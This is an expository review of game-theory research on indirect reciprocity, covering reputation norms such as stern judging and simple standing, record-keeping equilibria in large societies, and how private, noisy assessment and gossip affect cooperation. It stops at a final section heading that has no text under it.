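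The results were similar when the researchers replaced the recipient's previous label with the donor's. When they also reduced agents' payoffs for using complicated action rules, performance fell most under the fourth-order norms. The same three researchers had earlier reported, in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (2016), that the best norms for cooperation depend on the size of the community, but that stern judging was the most successful across the sizes they studied.

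Knowing whether the recipient is bad now helped a great deal, but adding whether it was bad before didn't improve the best result. The search covered only one additional past label, so it doesn't rule out every use of a longer history.

Murase and Hilbe examined a different addition, in which an encounter can change the recipient's label as well as the donor's. Observers might, for example, sympathise with someone who has been refused help. Such norms can correct mistaken labels sooner, but those that do so quickly need a larger benefit from cooperation to be stable.

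### What a third label adds

A label with three values takes about 1.6 bits. Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2012), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, found that this small increase can make image scoring work under certain assumptions. In their main model, labels are positive, neutral or negative. Each good verdict moves an agent up one level and each bad verdict moves it down one. With 2% of intended help failing and 2% of judgements wrong, image scoring sustained cooperation in more than 94% of encounters once b was about twice c.

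Most agents in the stable populations help positive and neutral recipients but refuse negative ones. A positive donor who refuses a negative recipient drops only to neutral, so most others still help it, and it soon recovers by helping someone. A defector keeps refusing and falls to negative. The neutral label therefore partly makes up for the assessor not knowing whom the donor refused.

When b is 5 and c is 1, some stricter agents that refuse neutral recipients survive alongside the generous majority. As errors become very rare, the generous share approaches 1 − c/b, or 80%. At that point, a strict agent saves one point by refusing a neutral recipient but becomes neutral itself. It then has a 20% chance of meeting a strict donor and losing five points, so its expected loss is also one point.

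This fix has the same weakness as tolerant scoring. Tanabe and colleagues considered only donors who always respond the same way to a given label, so they left out agents who ignore labels and help at random as often as the others do.

With two labels and the same 2% error rates, stern judging also produces cooperation in about 94% of encounters. The third label therefore raises image scoring to the level that stern judging reaches with two labels.

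Murase, Kim and Baek (2021), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, extended Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search to third-order norms with three labels. An assessment rule then assigns one of three labels in each of 18 situations, and there are 512 action rules. After removing norms that differed only in the names of the labels, they checked the remaining 33 billion or so on a supercomputer. With error rates of 0.1%, they found 2,067,861 norms that were stable and cooperative at every ratio of b to c they tried between 1.1 and 10.

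About half of these norms work essentially like the leading eight. The others relax the four principles. Some demote a donor from good to neutral for refusing a bad recipient, even though the donor followed the norm. Others make a bad agent take two steps to become good again. In one example, the agent must first help a good recipient to become neutral, then refuse a good recipient to become good. This rule is odd but stable, because helping once is a large enough sacrifice to deter defection.

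The additional label thus creates far more ways to sustain cooperation, but it can raise the level of cooperation only slightly. A norm had to reach 99% cooperation to count as successful, and stern judging already exceeds that with two labels at the same error rates.

### Who needs the context?

Under stern judging, a donor needs only the recipient's one-bit label to decide whether to help, but whoever judges the donor must know both that label and what the donor did. In Pacheco and colleagues' model, only one onlooker per encounter needs to know both, because everyone else accepts that onlooker's verdict.

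A small extension of the error calculation shows that labels stay mostly accurate even if the assessor only occasionally knows the recipient's label. Suppose the assessor knows it in a share k of encounters and otherwise judges by the action alone, as under image scoring. If everyone discriminates and 1% of judgements are wrong, 98% of agents are labelled good when k is one half, and about 92% when k is one tenth.

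Making donors willing to refuse bad recipients takes more context. With b = 5 and c = 1, a donor under stern judging does better to refuse a bad recipient only if k, the share of encounters in which the assessor knows the context, exceeds about 40%. Below that, the risk of a bad label for an unexplained refusal outweighs the benefits of saving c and avoiding possible blame for helping. Under simple standing, helping earns a good label unless the assessor errs, so k must exceed about 80%.

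## How much must a record hold for cooperation to be an equilibrium?

Stern judging and simple standing work only if someone keeps everyone's label up to date, and many communities have nobody to do that. Economists have therefore asked whether a community can cooperate using records that cover only an agent's own encounters.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, found that cooperation can be an equilibrium if each agent's record includes what its partners did to it. A record of only the agent's own actions is enough in some games but not in mutual giving, no matter how far back the record goes.

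### The model

The population is so large that no individual affects the whole. In each round, everyone meets a random partner, and both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player then survives to the next round with probability γ, so an average life lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 100 rounds if γ = 0.99. Newcomers with blank records replace those who die. Partners see only each other's records, which may contain errors.

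The model has no first round, and Clark and colleagues look for steady states, in which the share of players with each possible record stays constant as individual players enter and leave. They also require the equilibrium to be strict at every pair of records. Their positive results apply when lives are very long and errors very rare, the conditions most favorable to cooperation. They count cooperation as sustainable if the share of players who cooperate can approach 100% under those conditions.

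They distinguish three kinds of record by what can affect an update, apart from the agent's existing record:

| Kind of record | What can affect an update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The agent's own action | An image score, or a list of everything the agent has done |
| Second-order | The agent's action and its partner's action | A list of the outcomes of the agent's encounters |
| Interdependent | Both actions and the partner's record | A label under simple standing or stern judging |

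The kinds of record differ in where their information comes from, not in how much they hold. A one-bit stern-judging label is interdependent, while a complete list of an agent's own actions is only first-order. Online platforms use both of the simpler kinds. eBay users know nothing about how a seller's past partners behaved, while Airbnb users can look up the feedback that a prospective partner left about earlier partners.

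### Gains and losses from defecting

Clark and colleagues rescale the prisoner's dilemma so that each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Two numbers then describe the game. The gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates is g, and the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects is l.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −l |
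| You defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Mutual giving is the two-way donation game, in which helping always costs c and two helpers earn b − c each. After rescaling,

g = l = c/(b − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, both are 0.25.

In other games the two numbers differ. Mobbing a predator is dangerous, but much less so if others join in, so l is larger than g. Economists call this strategic complementarity. The opposite is true of the prisoner's dilemma in Axelrod and Hamilton's article on the evolution of cooperation, where g = 1 and l = 0.5. When firms compete, either number can be larger, depending on whether the firms choose prices or quantities.

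### Why both players' actions are enough

With second-order records, players can sustain any action that, when everyone takes it, gives each of them more than the lowest payoff a partner can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that lowest payoff is 0, which a player gets by defecting against a defector. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, so players can sustain it for any values of g and l.

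The strategy sorts players into good and bad standing, and everyone starts in good standing. Two players in good standing cooperate with each other, but if either is in bad standing, both defect. A player in good standing keeps it unless one player cooperates and the other defects. A player in bad standing returns to good standing after a set number of mutual defections.

Suppose Bob is in bad standing and meets Ann, who is in good standing. Both see the records, so both defect. Ann's record then shows that she defected against someone who defected, so she keeps her good standing. Her record doesn't need to include Bob's standing, because his defection reveals it. Others therefore don't have to check how Bob treated Carl, how Carl treated others, and so on.

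The direction of the incentives doesn't depend on g or l. If Ann defects on a cooperator, she gains g once but loses her standing. If she cooperates with Bob, she loses both l and her standing. With b = 5 and c = 1, one round of punishment is enough when errors are rare, so the record needs only one bit. A player who cheats gains one point and then misses out on four. If 1% of outcomes are misrecorded, no more than about 1% of players are in bad standing at any time.

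The rule is crude in one respect. If a player in good standing cheats Ann, Ann loses her standing too, because her record looks the same as if she had cooperated with someone she should have refused.

The method also requires both players to act, and to act simultaneously. If Ann is only a donor and Bob only a recipient, Bob does nothing that could reveal his standing, and the record of their encounter holds only Ann's action. A different problem arises if one player moves first. Suppose Bob, in bad standing, cooperates before Ann has chosen. Her record will show only that her partner cooperated, so she does best to cooperate too. Bob is then treated as well as anyone else, so players have no reason to protect their standing. Clark and colleagues point out that interdependent records avoid this problem, because Ann's record can worsen if she cooperates with someone in bad standing. They also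 argue that simultaneous choice is a reasonable approximation when cooperation unfolds gradually within an encounter.

### Why a player's own actions may not be enough

With first-order records, defecting on a defector looks the same as defecting on a cooperator. Let F be the total future payoff that Ann loses if her record shows one more defection. F can depend on her record so far, but not on her present partner. She will cooperate with a cooperator if F is greater than g, and defect on a defector if F is less than l. To do both she needs

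g < F < l.

If g is at least as large as l, no value of F works. Each player then cooperates with everyone or defects on everyone, depending only on its own record. Since players ignore their partners' records, nobody loses anything by having a bad one. F is therefore zero and everyone defects, so Always Defect is the only strict equilibrium.

In mutual giving with b = 5 and c = 1, F would have to be both above and below 0.25. A plain image score fails for the same reason, even if it has more than one bit. An unlimited, error-free log of everything an agent has done also fails. One bit works if it takes account of both players' actions.

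The result is consistent with Berger and Grüne's finding that tolerant scoring is stable, because they tested it only against a limited set of rival strategies. Clark and colleagues let players choose any strategy and require that deviating leave them strictly worse off.

### When own actions can be enough

If l is greater than g, F can lie between them. Players can then be what Clark and colleagues call preciprocators, who cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate and defect on those they expect to defect. The difficulty is getting F into that range.

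The simplest strategy to try is a grim trigger, under which two players cooperate only if neither has ever defected. But when players live a long time, a clean record is so valuable that they would cooperate even with a known defector to protect theirs, and nobody would carry out the punishment.

Clark and colleagues solve this by dividing time into threads. With N threads, partners look only at the entries in each other's records from N rounds ago, 2N rounds ago and so on. Each player therefore has N separate reputations and uses them in rotation, so losing one does much less harm. If lives last 100 rounds on average, about 91 threads give a player a 40% chance of living long enough to use the same reputation again. Losing one reputation then lowers the player's expected future payoff by 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ and so on, or about 0.67. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, that loss is large enough to deter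 cheating and small enough that players will still punish.

Errors limit how large F can be. When a player with a good reputation meets one with a bad reputation, the first player defects and spoils their own reputation. In the example, each spoiled reputation spoils about 0.67 others, which equals the penalty, and the damage dies out. If the penalty were above 1, each error would spoil a growing number of reputations. This kind of strategy can therefore deter cheating only if g is below 1.

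When the gain from cheating is larger, some players have to cooperate even with partners who will defect. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. In their construction, players start as defectors, become preciprocators after a certain number of recorded defections, and become supercooperators after more. One further defection makes them defectors for good. A supercooperator therefore has the most to lose from defecting, so it will accept a loss of l to protect its record. Supercooperators also lose their standing more slowly, which leaves fewer defectors for preciprocators to punish and so keeps the preciprocators' records cleaner too.

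There cannot be too many supercooperators, because defectors live off them. Let s be their share of the population and p the share of preciprocators. A defector earns s(1 + g) per round, and this must be less than 1, or newcomers would defect all their lives. Keeping preciprocators from cheating also requires

p + s(l − g) > g.

When g is 1 or more, the most favourable case for cooperation is when s is just under 1/(1 + g) and everyone else is a preciprocator. The left side is then l/(1 + g), so cooperation requires l > g + g².

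Cooperation is therefore possible if g is below 1 and l is greater than g, or if l is greater than g + g². The value that l must exceed jumps from 1 to 2 as g rises past 1. If neither condition holds, Always Defect is the only equilibrium that is both strict and coordination-proof.

An equilibrium is coordination-proof if two partners never play one equilibrium of their encounter when another would make at least one of them better off and neither worse off, counting the effect on their future. Without this condition, an equilibrium could depend on pairs defecting only because each expects the other to, although both would gain by cooperating. The second-order strategies for the prisoner's dilemma can also meet this condition. The result for g at or above l does not depend on the condition.

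Whether cooperation is an equilibrium also depends on noise. If records were perfect and nobody had ever defected, a grim trigger could sustain full cooperation in some games where these conditions fail.

### Counting defections

*Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) earlier studied a simpler strategy that needs only a count of each player's defections. Two players cooperate if each has fewer than K recorded defections, and both defect otherwise. A player who reaches K stays in bad standing for life.

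The limit K has to suit the population. If it is too low, errors and justified defections eventually put most long-lived players in bad standing. If it is too high, newcomers can defect safely for years.

Let μ be the share of players in good standing. When lives are long and errors rare, one more recorded defection costs a newcomer μ, which must be greater than g. A player one defection short of the limit has more to lose. It earns μ per round and keeps its standing each round with probability μ, so its standing is worth μ + μ² + μ³ and so on, or μ/(1 − μ). This must be less than l, or the player would cooperate with defectors to save its record. Both conditions hold only if

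g < μ < l/(1 + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the share of players in good standing can range from 50% to about 71%. Partners cooperate only when both are in good standing, so cooperation occurs in at most 51% of encounters. Threads can raise cooperation close to 100% in the same game, but they require a dated list of actions. Clark and colleagues report very similar results for other strategies that use only the number of times a player took each action.

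Clark and colleagues found that letting good deeds repair a record doesn't raise the maximum. Where a population settles can also depend on its initial records. One of their examples with K = 2 has three steady states, and a population that starts with worse records than those in the least cooperative state will settle in that state.

### Leaving instead of retaliating

Records of only a player's own past actions fail to sustain cooperation in mutual giving. Players punish a cheat by refusing to give, but this is also what the cheat did, and it benefits the player who refuses. Clark and colleagues show that this obstacle disappears if players can punish in a way they would not be tempted to use on a cooperator.

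If players can leave a match, a record of who has cheated can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both players get 0 when either leaves. The rule is to cooperate with anyone who has never cheated and leave anyone who has, and only cheating counts against a player's record. With b = 5 and c = 1, Ann earns four points by cooperating with a good partner and nothing by leaving, so she has no reason to leave good partners even if leaving is never punished. If she cheats, she gains one extra point, but later partners leave her. The record doesn't have to show whom she left or why, but it must distinguish leaving from cheating. If both appeared as "did not help", a player who left a cheater would look like a cheater too.

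The equilibrium is strict only if a player whose partner leaves does slightly worse by staying than by leaving too, perhaps because staying wastes some effort. If the two payoffs are equal, the strategy is still an equilibrium but not a strict one.

The same logic favours own-action records in markets where only one side can cheat. A buyer who avoids a dishonest seller is acting in their own interest and does not have to justify the refusal. Clark and colleagues find that a limit on the seller's recorded offences can always support efficient trade in such markets.

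Another remedy is for a punisher to mark its defection as punishment by visibly giving something up. The sacrifice must be greater than g, so that nobody gains by passing off cheating as punishment, and less than l, so that punishing is still worthwhile. In mutual giving, g equals l, so no sacrifice meets both conditions.

These results bear on a debate about human cooperation. Boyd, Bowles, Gintis and others argued that self-interest alone cannot explain why people enforce cooperation, partly because justified punishment is hard to tell from misconduct. Baumard and Guala replied that people mostly avoid cheats rather than punish them. Clark and colleagues consider their results consistent with that view.

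### Cooperation without strict incentives

*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) reached a much more favourable conclusion about own-action records. It showed that players can sustain cooperation when they see only their partners' past actions. The players ignore their own past play when choosing and are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

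In mutual giving, suppose everyone always gives to partners who gave last time, and gives 80% of the time to partners who refused. Giving costs Ann one point and raises the chance that her next partner will give to her by 20 percentage points. A gift is worth 5 points to her, so she gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on average and breaks even if she is sure of another round. She therefore loses nothing by following the rule, so everyone can follow it, and everyone gives. In *Micro Theory Reading Group*, seminar slides on Takahashi's results, Celiktemur (2011) reports that a record of one past action is enough when g = l. When g and l differ, equilibria of this type need records of unlimited length, but they exist for any g and l if players are patient enough.

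Takahashi showed that the equilibrium survives mistakes in carrying out actions, but indifference makes it fragile in other ways. Ann does equally well whatever she does, so she has no reason to look at Bob's record. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a record has any cost. Awaya restored cooperation by letting players send each other costless messages.

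In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) tested such equilibria by adding a few agents who follow fixed strategies regardless of payoff. Each player sees a random sample of its partner's past actions. Because the fixed agents behave differently from the rest, a sample with more defections now indicates that the partner is more likely to defect.

If g is greater than l, players gain most from defecting against a partner who is likely to cooperate, so they are more inclined to cooperate with partners who have bad records. An agent who always defects then does better than anyone who cooperates, and only defection survives. If l is greater than g, cooperation is possible when players see at least two actions. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, players are indifferent, and some defect while others cooperate.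 If players see only one action, cooperation also requires g to be no greater than 1.

Heller and Mohlin's published theorem that only defection is stable covers games in which g is greater than l. In mutual giving, g equals l, which Heller and Mohlin describe as a knife-edge exception, although Berger and Grüne cited them for the view that only defection is stable in that case.

The following table compares the verdicts for six games. Under Takahashi's approach, patient players can cooperate in all of them.

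| Game | Both players' actions, strict | Own actions, strict and coordination-proof | Count of defections with a limit | Sample of two or more own actions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual giving, g = l = 0.25 | Yes | No | No | Borderline |
| Axelrod and Hamilton's payoffs, g = 1, l = 0.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| g = 0.5, l = 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| g = 0.5, l = 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with up to 71% in good standing | Yes |
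| g = 1.5, l = 2.5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| g = 1.5, l = 4 | Yes | Yes, with supercooperators | No | Yes |

Whether a record can support cooperation depends on the kind of equilibrium required and the population assumed, most clearly in the fifth game. Heller and Mohlin's players live forever, care equally about all future rounds and may be indifferent between cooperating and defecting after seeing one defection. Clark and colleagues require players to strictly prefer the action their strategy prescribes, in a population where people die, newcomers arrive and errors accumulate. Takahashi's model also leaves out turnover.

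### When more information hurts

Heller and Mohlin also let players see what their partner's past opponents did. Cooperation then survives if and only if g is less than (l + 1)/2. Mutual giving with b = 5 and c = 1 meets this condition, but Axelrod and Hamilton's payoffs do not. Clark and colleagues, however, found that recording both players' actions is enough for cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma.

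The difference arises partly from whether partners see the same information. In Clark and colleagues' model, Ann and Bob both see the same two records, so if Bob is in bad standing, both know it and both defect. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each sees a private sample of the other's past actions. Ann may happen to see Bob's worst actions while Bob sees nothing wrong with Ann, so she defects while he cooperates, and her justified punishment looks like cheating.

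Heller and Mohlin found a remedy that uses less information. If players can see what a partner did to cooperators but not to defectors, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma. Future partners then don't see when a player punished a defector, so the record doesn't have to show that the punishment was justified. But whoever keeps the record must still know what both players did to decide what to leave out.

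Similarly, *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) cites research by Bhaskar and Thomas in which coarse or finite records can be essential for a community to enforce cooperation.

### Status labels

Economists showed in the 1990s that labels are enough to sustain cooperation. Kandori's result, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, covers labels such as a reputation, membership or a licence. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995), in *Social Norms and Random Matching Games*, called the label a status and proved a similar result for very large populations. Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, also found that a simple local information system can support any mutually beneficial outcome among patient players who live forever.

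These are interdependent records, since a player's new label can depend on its partner's label. They therefore avoid the obstacle that own-action records face, and the values of g and l do not matter. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite's proof used a grim trigger and assumed no errors. With errors, permanent punishment would leave more and more players in bad standing. Clark and colleagues showed that the conclusion holds with rare errors and a changing population, and that the update does not need the partner's label when both players act at the same time.

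### Who writes the record?

All these theorems assume the record is honest. An own-action record is fairly easy to collect. If Ann only reports what Bob did, her report does not affect her own record, so she has no reason to lie. Clark and colleagues leave open how a society could obtain a record with more information.

When two parties rate each other, each has a reason to withhold a bad rating, because the other may retaliate. Wolitzky describes evidence that in 2006 and 2007 eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who gave them bad ratings. In 2008 eBay moved to a system that rates only sellers. People may also be able to discard a bad record by returning under a new name. Friedman and Resnick showed that, when mistakes are possible, this limits how well a community can do even if its members are very patient. One response is to require newcomers to cooperate with established members who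 sometimes defect on them.

A more serious problem arises when players control what goes into their own records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies players who decide whether to disclose evidence of their past actions. It proves that, in the prisoner's dilemma, players who live long enough will almost always defect. With lives of intermediate length, some cooperation is possible if the players' actions are substitutes, but none if they are complements. Complementarity can thus prevent cooperation when players choose what to reveal, although it makes cooperation possible when a third party records each player's actions.

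## What happens when observers disagree about who is good?

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment when they searched for the leading eight. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes public assessment as a central authority assigning each label and the population adopting it. Under private assessment, observers keep their own labels, which can differ when one observer misses or misreads an encounter.

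In a community of 100, a public reputation system stores 100 labels. Under private assessment, each member keeps an opinion of the 99 others, so the community stores 9,900. Yet this larger record can support far less cooperation, because donors no longer know how others will judge them.

### How one mistake spreads

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates the problem with three agents. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl all think well of one another. Bob helps Ann, but Carl misjudges Bob and labels him bad. Carl then refuses to help Bob and considers this justified, but Ann and Bob still think Bob is good, so they label Carl bad. The mistake about Bob has caused a disagreement about Carl. If Ann later refuses to help Carl, he will think badly of her too.

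Under public assessment, everyone would have shared Carl's mistake about Bob and so excused the refusal.

Whether a disagreement spreads depends on the assessment rule and on what the next donor does. Suppose Ann considers Bob good, Carl considers him bad, and both watch Dora meet him:

| Assessment rule | If Dora helps Bob | If Dora refuses Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Both label her good | Both label her bad |
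| Simple standing | Both label her good | Ann labels her bad, Carl good |
| Stern judging | Ann labels her good, Carl bad | Ann labels her bad, Carl good |
| Shunning | Ann labels her good, Carl bad | Both label her bad |

Donors in a cooperative population nearly always help, so simple standing usually brings observers back into agreement. Under stern judging, Ann and Carl will disagree about Dora whatever she does.

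### Why stern judging collapses

Suppose two observers see every encounter, and each misjudges it with probability m. Under stern judging, they disagree about a donor if they already disagreed about the recipient, unless exactly one of them errs. If they agreed about the recipient, they disagree about the donor only if exactly one errs. Let d be the chance that they disagree about a random agent, and let e = 2m(1 − m) be the chance that exactly one errs. After each agent has acted once as donor, the chance of disagreement is

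d′ = (1 − e)d + e(1 − d).

The share of agents that two observers disagree about settles at one half for any error rate m between zero and one half. With m = 0.01 and full agreement at the start, this share reaches about 25% after 17 rounds and about 43% after 50.

The labels become as random as the agreement between observers. A donor acts on its own opinion of the recipient, so an observer who makes no mistake labels the donor good only if the two agree about the recipient. When observers agree half the time, they label half of all donors good.

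Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, proved that the share of good labels in a large population falls to one half if observers sometimes misjudge encounters or sometimes miss them. In one simulation, 100 agents each saw 99% of encounters and misjudged 1% of those they saw. They still mostly agreed after 50 encounters, but their opinions were in complete disorder after 5,000, when each agent had acted as donor about 50 times.

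With b = 5 and c = 1, agents who follow stern judging then give and receive help half the time and earn 2 points per round. Half of the observers also label a defector good, so it earns 2.5, and defectors can take over the population.

### How the rest of the leading eight fare

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated each of the leading eight norms in a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each onlooker had a 90% chance of seeing an encounter and, if they saw it, a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or refusal for help, so there were about two misperceptions per encounter. Agents could follow the norm, help everyone or help no one. They tended to copy those who earned more, and occasionally switched at random.

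Only consistent standing did well against both unconditional helpers and defectors. Populations that could adopt it did so 89% of the time, but even then cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. Under standing and staying, unconditional helpers repeatedly replaced the norm's followers, and defectors then replaced the helpers. Judging survived half the time, but its followers ended up considering everyone bad and helping no one.

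Simple standing, stern judging, L4 and L5 almost disappeared. Under these four norms, a bad agent becomes good by refusing to help another bad agent, so defectors can earn good labels by refusing to help each other. In a population with equal numbers of a norm's followers, unconditional helpers and defectors, the followers considered between 31% and 50% of defectors good. Once most agents were defectors, the norm could hardly ever spread again.

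Hilbe and colleagues also calculated how a population recovers if one agent wrongly considers another bad and nobody makes further mistakes. Under simple standing, the population always recovers, in a number of encounters roughly proportional to its size, because the misjudged agent looks good again as soon as it helps anyone. Under stern judging, their formula gives an average of about 175 encounters for a population of 50. In one case in 50, the population never recovers, and the agent who made the mistake and everyone else permanently consider each other bad.

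Fujimoto and Ohtsuki judged simple standing more favourably than Hilbe and colleagues did because they asked a narrower question. Hilbe and colleagues measured how often a population followed a norm over the long run, including whether it could recover from universal defection. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether a few players using a rival strategy could do better once nearly everyone followed the norm. They studied very large populations in which everyone sees every encounter but each observer independently misjudges some.

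The first analysis covered the 16 second-order assessment rules, with donors helping only those they considered good. Simple standing was the only rule that could be stable with high cooperation. If observers misjudge a small share m of encounters, donors using it help about 1 − 2m of the time. With m = 10%, simple standing was stable when b was three times c, but not when b was 1.1 or 20 times c. Shunning could also be stable, but with hardly any cooperation. Stern judging was never stable, however rare the errors.

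In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), the same researchers tested all eight norms against unconditional helpers and defectors. The table compares their results with the simulations:

| Norm | Share following the norm, Hilbe and colleagues | Share always defecting, Hilbe and colleagues | Help among followers when errors are rare, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki | Ratios of b to c at which the norm is stable, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki |
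|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 30% | 66% | Nearly 100% | 1 to 2 |
| L2, consistent standing | 89% | 11% | About 80% | A wider range |
| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% | 1 to 2 |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% | 1 to 2 |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% | About 80% | A wider range |
| L6, stern judging | 0% | 100% | 50% | None |
| L7, staying | 24% | 70% | Nearly 100% | 1 to 2 |
| L8, judging | 50% | 50% | Below 50% | Only above roughly 5 to 10 |

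When observers disagree about who is good, the outcome depends mainly on how their norm treats a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Standing, simple standing, L4 and staying all label this donor good, so observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the donor, which keeps cooperation high. But these norms also label unconditional helpers good, and those helpers can invade if b is more than twice c.

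Under private assessment, with b = 5, c = 1 and 1% of judgements wrong, an agent that follows simple standing earns 3.92 points per round and an unconditional helper earns 3.95. Under public assessment with the same error rate, the follower earns 3.96, more than the unconditional helper. The follower does worse under private assessment because it sometimes refuses to help a recipient whom only it considers bad, and nearly everyone then labels the follower bad. Unconditional helpers avoid this because they never refuse anyone.

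Consistent standing and L5 label a good donor bad for helping a bad recipient. This identifies unconditional helpers, though it also lets disagreements spread. Under both rules, a bad donor becomes good by helping anyone, which keeps those disagreements from growing without limit. Under stern judging and judging, by contrast, a bad donor doesn't become good by helping a bad recipient.

The upper limit of 2 is consistent with the finding that simple standing was stable at a ratio of 3, because the rivals were different. In the first analysis, the most generous rivals meant to consider everyone good but sometimes refused someone by mistake. These refusals hurt their reputations, just as they hurt those of simple standing's followers. With b = 5, c = 1 and 1% of judgements wrong, such a rival earns about 3.91 points per round, slightly less than a follower.

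Fujimoto and Ohtsuki called for experiments on how people judge those who help bad recipients. In the experiment described in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, people consistently rated helping positively, which is closer to simple standing than to stern judging.

### How much agreement is enough

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, showed that the stability of cooperation depends on how closely observers' opinions match.

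Suppose Ann considers Bob bad, and let x be the chance that another observer considers him good. Under simple standing, helping Bob improves Ann's label only in the eyes of observers who consider him good. If they rarely misjudge her, she gains about xb by helping and gives up c, so she should refuse Bob only if

xb < c.

Under stern judging, helping Bob also costs Ann her good label in the eyes of anyone who considers him bad. She should then refuse him if

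(2x − 1)b < c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, x must be below 20% under simple standing and below 60% under stern judging. Donors must also want to help recipients they consider good, which requires the chance that another observer agrees with them to be above 20% under simple standing and above 60% under stern judging.

These conditions explain why, when everyone sees every encounter, simple standing is stable only if b < 2c. If errors are rare, Ann has misjudged about half the agents she considers bad, and others consider those agents good. Nearly everyone agrees with her about the other half, so x is one half, which gives b < 2c. With stern judging, observers agree about a recipient only half the time, so donors have no incentive to help anyone, even those they consider good.

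At the other extreme, only one random observer sees each encounter, and opinions are independent. Ann then can't infer from her own opinion of Bob what anyone else thinks of him, so she does best by helping everyone or no one. Murase and Hilbe proved that no norm can make cooperation evolutionarily stable in this case. An agent that helps at random as often as the others do is indistinguishable from them, even with finer scores or rules that use more context. The proof does not rule out stable mixtures of several strategies. Earlier research suggests that followers of simple standing and unconditional helpers can coexist and keep out defectors, but it is not known whether such mixtures can resist random helpers.

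Gossip can make opinions match more closely. Murase and Hilbe analysed a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which agents adopt one another's opinions between encounters. If g is the share of good opinions and τ the duration of gossip, an observer disagrees with someone who considers an agent good with probability

(1 − g)e^(−τ).

Without gossip, this probability is 1 − g, as it is for independent opinions. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% of judgements wrong, stern judging becomes stable once gossip reduces the probability by about 11%, but only about 56% of opinions are then good, so donors refuse to help in 44% of encounters. To keep 90% of opinions good, gossip must reduce the probability by about 54%.

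### Other ways to limit disagreement

Ways of limiting disagreement differ in how much information they require, as a community of 100 agents shows:

| Method | Bits stored for 100 agents | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Private labels alone | 9,900 | Nothing |
| Scores from −5 to +5 | About 34,000 | A scale that everyone shares |
| Two actions per judgement | 9,900 | Twice as many observations per judgement |
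| Gossip | 9,900 | Other observers' opinions |
| Judging from the donor's point of view | 9,900 | The donor's opinion of the recipient |
| One published label | 100 | Someone to issue it |

In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues replaced each private label with a score from −5 to +5. A good verdict raises the score by one, a bad verdict lowers it by one, and observers treat an agent as good if its score is zero or higher. One misjudgement therefore rarely changes how an observer treats an agent with a high score, so fewer mistakes lead to refusals that others consider unjustified.

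With the same population size, payoffs and error rate as in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, populations followed the norms standing, consistent standing and staying more than 80% of the time, and judging almost 70% of the time. Under the first three norms, cooperation stayed above 80% even when observers misread 10% of the actions they saw.

Simple standing, stern judging, L4 and L5 still lost to defectors when scores were finer. Finer scores correct mistakes, but under these norms defectors improve their reputations by refusing to help one another, even when nobody makes a mistake. Schmid and colleagues concluded that under private assessment, a norm should also never let a bad agent become good by refusing to help another bad agent.

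Cooperation under the four successful norms was highest with an intermediate number of reputation levels, because a long scale makes observers slow to recognise defectors. Moving from two levels to three reduced the share of time that populations followed consistent standing from 89% to 46%.

Observers could instead look at more actions before reaching a verdict. Suppose they use stern judging but check two of a donor's actions and label it bad only if both look bad. If each observer sees a different pair of actions, opinions are independent. An action then looks bad when the donor and the observer disagree about the recipient, which happens with probability 2g(1 − g), where g is the share of good opinions. Leaving out errors, the share after the next judgement is

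g′ = 1 − [2g(1 − g)]².

If 1% of judgements are wrong, the share of opinions that are good rises from 50% to 75%, then to 86%, 94% and 98%, and settles at about 99.99%. It would stay at 50% if each judgement were based on only one action.

Agents can exploit this leniency. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that refuses one recipient in ten at random earns about 4.04 points per round, compared with 4.00 for everyone else. Tolerant scoring has the same problem when errors are rare.

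Observers can also judge a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* reports that this form of empathy can restore cooperation, but that it takes mental effort and is open to abuse. A donor who wants to avoid helping can claim to think badly of everyone.

### What a single published label buys, and what it costs

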